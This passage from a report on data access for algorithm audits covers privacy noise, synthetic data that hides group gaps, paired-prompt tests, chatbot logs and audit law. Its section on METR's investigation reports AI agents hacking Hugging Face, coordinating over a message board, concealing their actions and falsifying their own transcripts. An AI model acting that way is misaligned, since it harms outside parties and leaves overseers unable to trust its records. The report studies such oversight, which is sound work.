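Doubling the size of a group halves the effect of the noise on its rate but reduces the sampling error by only about 30%. At an approval rate of 24%, noise causes more error than sampling only in groups of fewer than about 50 people at ε = 0.5, or fewer than about 5,100 at ε = 0.05. The Dutch inquiry's percentages imply that the risk model selected roughly 1,900 people of foreign origin and 1,500 others. Even with noise at ε = 0.05, the inquiry's odds ratio would probably have been between 7.8 and 9.0.

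A confusion matrix uses the privacy budget only once, because each person appears in only one cell, but each further table about the same people uses more of it. If the lender publishes four such tables at ε = 0.5 each, the total is 2, and including a person's record can make the combined results up to 7.4 times as likely as they would be without it. An auditor who wants many breakdowns must accept more noise in each or persuade the holder to allow weaker privacy.

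In the simulations, noisy counts were usable at ε = 0.05 when the audit covered more than 5,000 people. With 1,000 people, ε had to be about 0.5. Zaccour and colleagues thought misreadings were unlikely under these conditions, although many estimates fell outside the baseline interval. In the large-gap versions, the following shares of estimates fell inside the baseline interval.

| Records in the audit | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
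|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, all 7,750 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Parole, 5,000 | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Parole, 1,000 | 12% | 41% | 52% |
| Health, all 66,525 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Health, 5,000 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Health, 1,000 | 4% | 8% | 20% |

Some of the low figures have little to do with privacy. The baseline range for the health data is narrow because it comes from 66,525 records. Even without noise, an estimate from 1,000 records should fall inside that range only about 20% of the time, as it did at ε = 1. The noise caused the drop from 20% to 4%. For the small-gap versions, the paper gives identical figures for 5,000 and 1,000 records, which looks like a copying error.

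Intersecting groups are the hardest to audit when noise is added, because they are small. If an auditor divides 5,000 people into 40 combinations of sex, ethnicity and age, the average group has 125 members, and at ε = 0.05 the noise could change its selection rate by almost 50 percentage points. People in small groups may also be the easiest to identify, so the data holder has a good reason to want more noise in those groups' results.

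### Fewer records, columns and values

Cutting the number of records often reduced accuracy more than adding moderate noise did. With 30% of the audit records, 68% of estimates fell inside the baseline interval, and with 3% of the records, only 22% did. In one case the true gap was 7 points against Black people, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 and about 25% of samples of 500 showed a gap against white people.

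That risk is higher than an auditor with one system and one random sample would face. By the sampling formula given earlier, a random sample of 1,000 parole records should reverse a 7-point gap only about 1% of the time. The simulation also included variation among 100 retrained models and additional variation from resampling, which probably account for much of the extra risk.

Deleting columns affects the result only if it happens before the model runs. An organisation that runs its model on complete records can then delete every column except the output, the outcome and the group without changing the measured gap. But if the auditor has to query the model with incomplete records, the outputs may change. The parole and health data sets each had 18 input variables, and the researchers removed the least important ones first. Estimates became unreliable after five to seven removals from the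 parole data, but after only two or three from the health data, and large gaps shrank towards zero.

An auditor who doesn't know the full list of inputs may not notice that one is missing. The safest arrangement is for the organisation to supply outputs from complete records along with a list of all the variables, including the deleted ones.

Missing values cause a different problem when they are more common in one group. Zaccour and colleagues cite an audit of a candidate-screening system that found this pattern. In their own test, they deleted values of the five most important variables for the disadvantaged group only. With 1% of the values missing, 72% of estimates stayed inside the baseline interval. That share fell to 37% with 5% missing and to 6% with 20% missing. The missing values made small gaps look larger and large gaps look somewhat smaller. Auditors can easily count missing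 values for each group before they calculate anything else.

An auditor without any outputs needs far more records, because most of them go into training a copy of the model. The simulation used 70% for training and 30% for measurement. To get 90% of parole estimates inside the baseline interval, the auditor would need roughly 20,000 records, about 160% more than the 7,750 in the original audit set. This assumes that the auditor knows the model's type and settings and has real records like those used to train it. Zaccour and colleagues warn that the copy is otherwise very likely to give misleading results.

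A developer can also use differential privacy while training the model, which protects the people in the training data but not those in the audit data. On the parole data, this reduced accuracy from 67% to between 62% and 64%. The gaps also varied more between samples, so auditors of such models need more records. Missing columns distorted large gaps more than they did for models trained without differential privacy.

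### Why synthetic data can hide a gap

Synthetic data come from a generator that learns statistical patterns from the real records and produces artificial ones with similar patterns. They seem to solve most of these problems, since the auditor gets individual records that belong to nobody, and the consultancy Deloitte and Algorithm Audit both present them as a tool for audits. But the generator can't learn every relationship between the variables, and an audit may depend on one it misses.

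Suppose a lender approves everyone who has savings. It has 1,000 majority applicants, 50% of whom have savings, and 1,000 minority applicants, 30% of whom do. The north has 600 majority and 400 minority applicants, and the south has 400 majority and 600 minority applicants. A synthetic data generator captures how many people from each group live in each district and how common savings are there, but not the direct link between group and savings.

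- In the north, 300 majority and 120 minority applicants have savings, so the district's rate is 42%.
- In the south, 200 majority and 180 minority applicants have savings, so the rate is 38%.
- In the synthetic data, the majority's rate is 0.6 × 42% + 0.4 × 38% = 40.4%.
- The minority's rate is 0.4 × 42% + 0.6 × 38% = 39.6%.

An auditor who runs the lender's model on the synthetic records will find a gap of 0.8 points instead of 20, even though the generator adds no privacy noise. The records would pass a casual inspection because the generator has reproduced the size of each group, the population of each district and the total number of people with savings.

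Zaccour and colleagues tested four generators, and the synthetic records from all four understated any gap in the real ones. When the real gap was large, fewer than 1% of estimates fell inside the baseline interval. PrivBayes, the only differentially private generator, made the groups look equal whether the real gap was small or large. The noise it adds for privacy was probably not the main cause, because changing its ε from 1 to 5 made almost no difference and the three generators without noise also understated the gaps.

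PrivBayes did well on one measure, the difference in true positive rates in the original parole data, where 84% of its estimates fell inside the baseline interval. The real difference was probably close to zero, in which case a generator that always produces data with equal rates would be right by accident.

### Favourable studies of synthetic data

Yuan and Wang (2025) are more optimistic. In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, they propose that an auditor receive the real records, make a synthetic copy at ε = 1 and destroy the originals so that hackers can't steal them later. They tested this with five models on three data sets, using six measures of the gap between women and men. For every model, the real and synthetic results differed by less than 10 percentage points on average, and Yuan and Wang conclude that synthetic data are a good approximation.

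This test is too lenient because many of the real gaps were small. Based on the paper's figures, an auditor who reported zero for every gap would have done almost as well.

| Data and model | Average error with synthetic data | Average error if every gap were reported as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), random forest | 7.8 points | 9.2 points |
| Adult, logistic regression | 8.3 points | 9.7 points |
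| Adult, nearest neighbours | 9.5 points | 11.1 points |
| COMPAS, random forest | 7.3 points | 8.7 points |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

For the random forest on the Adult data, the gap in selection rates was 19.3 points on the real data and 1.1 points on the synthetic data. These results support the warning from Zaccour and colleagues more than they contradict it. Yuan and Wang deliberately used a general-purpose generator that keeps only some of the links between pairs of variables. They report that the results improved when they made the generator keep the link between sex and the outcome, as one would expect from the lender example.

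Ramineni and colleagues got better results with a different task. Before their work on bounds, they split complete data sets into one part with the protected attributes and another with the model's inputs, sharing a single variable, and then combined the parts into synthetic test records. On the COMPAS data, the best version reproduced the racial gap almost exactly. On the Adult data, the best versions came within 0.002 of the true impact ratio for sex and within 0.3 points of the average odds difference for race. The method did worse for age in a set of German credit records.

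These conditions were favourable because the two parts came from the same people, the researchers added no privacy noise, and one of the shared variables in the Adult data was family role, which nearly reveals a person's sex through values such as "husband" and "wife". A real auditor might have to combine a bank's records with a census through a much weaker link. The study's results also match those of Zaccour and colleagues on one point: CTGAN, a popular generator that both tested, was less accurate on nearly every measure, even though it had learned from the complete records.

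The choice of synthetic data generator matters. *Memisis* (2026) compared six on records of psychiatric diagnoses and found that a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, came closest to the original data. But the comparison used only 500 synthetic records per generator, and the paper cautions that error rates for the small Asian and Hispanic groups may be unreliable. Developers seldom test their generators for fairness. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) found that only two of seven representative methods for generating tables had been tested for it.

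Even with a better generator, the auditor would still depend on whoever runs it. In *P2NIA* (2025), a platform gives the auditor a single differentially private data set. This is more flexible than a fixed set of noisy counts because the auditor can calculate any measure from it without further loss of privacy. But if the platform makes the synthetic data, it could, by accident or on purpose, use a generator that hides the gap. The auditor should at least ask for noisy counts from the real records and check that the synthetic data reproduce them.

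### The legal duty to consider other data first

Under the first condition of Article 4a of the AI Act, organisations may use sensitive data only if synthetic or other data would not work, which pushes them towards these substitutes. The simulations support an argument that synthetic data often do not work for measuring a gap. They do not show that every generator fails, so to use sensitive data an organisation would need reasons that apply to its own data.

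Those reasons are hard to get, because showing that synthetic records hide an ethnic gap means comparing them with real records that include ethnicity, which is the information the organisation is seeking permission to use. The organisation can instead test the generator on sex or age, which are not special categories under the GDPR. If the synthetic data lose a known gap between men and women, the organisation has a good reason to distrust them on ethnicity. If they preserve it, that is weaker evidence that they can be trusted on ethnicity, because the ethnic gap may depend on different relationships in the data.

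Noisy counts are useful for passing results to an outside auditor, because counts with enough noise are easier to defend as anonymous than exact counts of small groups, but someone still has to collect the sensitive data. Zaccour and colleagues point out that synthetic records are not automatically anonymous, because some can still reveal facts about real people.

The GDPR's rule on data minimisation is also less of an obstacle than organisations sometimes suggest. It requires data to be "adequate" for the purpose, and Zaccour and colleagues argue that data too degraded for a reliable audit do not meet that standard. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a summary for general readers, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) recommend publishing group counts as a minimum and also giving auditors secure access to real records, with tools such as remote analysis.

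For any data the holder shares, the auditor needs to know the value of ε, the number of people behind each count, which columns and records the holder removed, and how it made any synthetic data. These details reveal nothing about any individual, and without them the auditor can't tell whether a gap is small or the privacy measures have hidden a larger one.

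## Data for auditing general-purpose AI models

An auditor of a hiring tool can sample from the people who apply for jobs. A language model has no single population to sample from, because one person may use it to plan lessons, another to debug software and a third to ask about a rash. If a model gave seriously wrong answers to 2% of programming requests, 4% of writing requests and 10% of health questions, its overall error rate would depend on how much of the audit sample came from each category.

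| Who uses the model | Programming | Writing | Health | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a public chatbot | 10% | 70% | 20% | 5.0% |
| A software company | 95% | 5% | 0% | 2.1% |
| A clinic's website | 0% | 10% | 90% | 9.4% |

All three overall rates are correct, but none is the error rate of the model itself. Vadlamani and colleagues make a similar point about teachers and software developers who use the same model, and warn that audits of performance across all tasks need care. An auditor should report each use separately, or at least say whose use an overall figure describes.

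Auditors draw on five main kinds of data.

| Data | What they cover | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for a test | Whatever the authors thought of | Very low, if the cases are invented |
| Paired prompts | The effect of one detail, such as a name | Low, unless they reuse real CVs or messages |
| Public conversation collections | People who agreed to share their chats | High, because anyone can read them |
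| Company usage logs | Most real use of one company's product | Very high, so outsiders rarely see them |
| Agent transcripts | Each step an AI agent took on a task | High, because agents handle files, passwords and other people's data |

### Prompts written for a test

Written prompts let an auditor test rare and dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, contains 5,000 conversations about health. Chatbot replies have no recorded outcomes to check them against, so 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging them. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% and the older GPT-4o scored 32%.

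These scores are useful for comparing models, but they do not mean that o3 failed 40% of real patients, because the test's designers chose the mix of emergencies and routine questions. The conversations are also public, so later models may have trained on them.

Test authors also tend to write about what they know. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. Local authors can make a test far more realistic, but they can't repeat it on the next model if someone else controls the computers and model access.

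### Paired prompts

In a paired test, the auditor sends the same request twice and changes one detail. For example, an auditor could send a model 1,000 CVs, each once under a typically white name and once under a typically Black name, and ask whom to interview. The test is efficient, and it requires no data on real users' race or sex because the auditor chooses the names.

| | Interview under the Black name | Reject under the Black name |
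|---|---|---|
| Interview under the white name | 240 | 60 |
| Reject under the white name | 30 | 670 |

The model recommends interviews for 30% of the CVs under white names and 27% under Black names. Only the 90 CVs with different results contribute to the gap. With n pairs, of which b favour one name and c favour the other,

SE = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] ÷ n

Here the margin of error is 1.96 × √89.1 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.9 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 3-point gap. If the auditor had used different CVs for each group, the margin would have been about 4 points and the result would have been inconclusive.

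Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor should send some CVs twice under the same name to see how often the answer changes by chance.

The wording around the CV can affect an audit's result more than the number of pairs. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested commercial models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. When they added realistic details to the prompt, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed bias, and an auditor who had tested only the bare prompt would probably have passed these models. An auditor of an employer's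 system should therefore use that employer's actual instructions, which the employer has to supply.

### Public conversation collections

Real conversations include requests that no test author would think of. Zhao, Ren and colleagues built the best-known public collection, *WildChat* (2024), by gathering a million conversations from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. These people are unlikely to be typical users, and they may hold back their most personal questions.

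In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found personally identifiable information in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the code-editing requests they examined. Chatbot users often paste in a letter or file without removing the names, and the people named have not agreed to share their information.

Developers can also tune their models to a public source. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. A company with many of these conversations can train on them and improve its models' ranking on the site without improving the models as much elsewhere. Auditors can still use public conversations to find topics worth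 testing, but they should write new prompts for the test itself.

### Company usage logs

Only the company that runs a chatbot knows what most people use it for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.1 million conversations from OpenAI's logs. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and programming only 4.2% of messages. An auditor could use such shares to weight the results of separate tests in an overall figure, as in the first table.

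However, the weights would soon be out of date, because the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in a year. The study also covered only consumer accounts, so it gives no weights for companies that build ChatGPT's models into their own products. It left out people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and their conversations may be more sensitive than average.

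Logs are also the best place to look for rare failures, but finding them takes a lot of reading. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, an auditor needs a random sample of about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Reading them at one minute each would take 500 hours, and the auditor would see thousands of strangers' private messages.

### Summaries of private conversations

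Companies have a model do most of this reading. Anthropic's system, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), works roughly as follows.

1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, again without personal details.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or users.
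5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information and removes any that fail.

Staff can then see, for example, how many conversations were about debugging websites without opening any of them. The researchers tested the system on artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

The fourth step protects people with unusual problems, but it can also hide unusual failures. If a model gives dangerous advice to 12 people with the same rare disease, their group may be too small to appear. To find such cases, an auditor needs a search designed for them.

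Searching for something rare creates another problem. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations contain dangerous advice. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones. The company would report a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

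In this example, that gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%. But if the false positive rate were 1.05%, the corrected figure would fall by more than half. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, also cautioned that small differences in measurement could change such figures significantly.

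An outsider can check parts of this process. Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifiers' answers with human judgements on WildChat conversations, and anyone can repeat that comparison if the company publishes its instructions to the classifier. An auditor could also open test accounts, hold a few hundred conversations of a known kind and ask the company how many its system counted from those accounts. This would measure how many cases the system misses without exposing any real user.

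Neither check can establish that the company ran the system on all its logs or published every result. For that, the auditor needs access to the logs, or at least the right to have its own code run on them.

### Agent transcripts and METR's investigation at OpenAI

An agent's transcript records the commands it ran, the results it got and often its written reasoning. An auditor can use it to check whether the agent completed its task honestly. METR's investigation of the agents that hacked Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented case of outsiders using such records.

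| Term | What was agreed or provided |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research |
| Time at OpenAI | Six days over three visits, from 29 July to 16 August 2026 |
| Scope | Seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers, in some depth |
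| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model involved |
| Payment | None, but METR used roughly $400,000 of free model access |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, whether the test had contributed, what happened and in what order, and how the agents collaborated, reasoned and concealed their actions. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were out of scope.

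About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated after the incident and restricted from research access. The investigators could read the reasons an agent gave for its actions, but they could not change its instructions and see whether it would act differently.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way will include few agents that didn't take part, so auditors can't use it to estimate what share did. After METR raised the gaps in the data, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. METR's final estimate was that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

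To test whether this set was complete, METR drew 100 random messages and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. It concluded that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the messages, although many transcripts were missing small parts. Other auditors could do the same. If an auditor looks for 100 random items in a company's file and finds them all, the file is probably missing no more than about 3% of such items.

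An agent may also tamper with its own record. METR estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had deliberately falsified. The cases it found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Auditors should therefore compare transcripts with logs the agent could not alter.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model missed a large amount of data in an early draft of one figure, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models under investigation. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but was not confident it would have detected them. Using a model from another developer might have been safer, though OpenAI would have had to give that model access to its transcripts.

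METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. Both views have some merit, because OpenAI shared far more than outsiders usually get and provided more data when METR asked, but it could have refused at any point. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on frontier models.

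Six days was also too short to establish the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and could take weeks or months.

### Control over what auditors publish

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, on intellectual property grounds, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. An auditor who depends on companies' invitations can feel this pressure even if the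 company never asks for a finding to be removed.

Other auditors were negotiating similar terms that autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence" days later.

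The companies' main concern was that embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could take trade secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, which seems a reasonable way to prevent leaks. They also discussed having company staff watch evaluators at work, but this might make employees less willing to speak openly to the evaluators.

Deciding what to keep secret is harder for general-purpose models than for hiring tools. An auditor can publish a hiring tool's selection rates without revealing how the tool works. But details of how a company trained a general-purpose model may be both a valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model is dangerous. Another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

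*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Anthropic and OpenAI told Reuters. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms until those firms understood its models. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve reports as a whole, but normally cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts. Reuters' sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

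OpenAI's stated practice is the better of the two because readers at least learn that something is missing. A right of approval lets a company block a report altogether, and a new firm is the least able to object. Adan and colleagues argue that independence also requires being able to repeat tests and continue the work over time, which freedom to publish does not provide.

### Illinois SB 315 and the White House Accord

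In the United States, a state law will soon require the largest developers to hire auditors, and a voluntary agreement will commit them to do so. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the law, SB 315, on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

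The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

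The Illinois bill gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the same right. The bill's audit section does not mention training data, usage logs, transcripts or permission to query the model, so auditors and developers will have to argue over what is necessary.

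The purpose of the audit limits that argument. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety rules, which mainly require it to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. An auditor could reasonably ask for the transcripts behind the developer's published risk assessment, but would find it much harder to justify asking for ordinary users' conversations. The law also does not require anyone to measure differences between groups.

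The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't copy anything may be unable to analyse thousands of transcripts unless the developer provides computers and software. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days. It may redact the report for reasons such as trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those reasons allow. The report must state what kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor tested the model or only reviewed documents.

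The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement from September 2026 between the US government and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee to review compliance by then.

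| | Illinois SB 315 (engrossed bill) | White House deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Legal duty | Voluntary |
| Timing | Yearly audits from 2028 | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Data access | "Reasonably necessary" materials, with no list of data | Not specified |
| Publication | Redacted report within 30 days | Not specified |

The first auditors under the Accord will therefore have to negotiate their own access. They may also have to start work before the companies' minimum standards are in place, when they will have little to measure the controls against. Before signing, an auditor should at least agree in writing which versions of the model it may query, and get the right to draw its own sample of transcripts.
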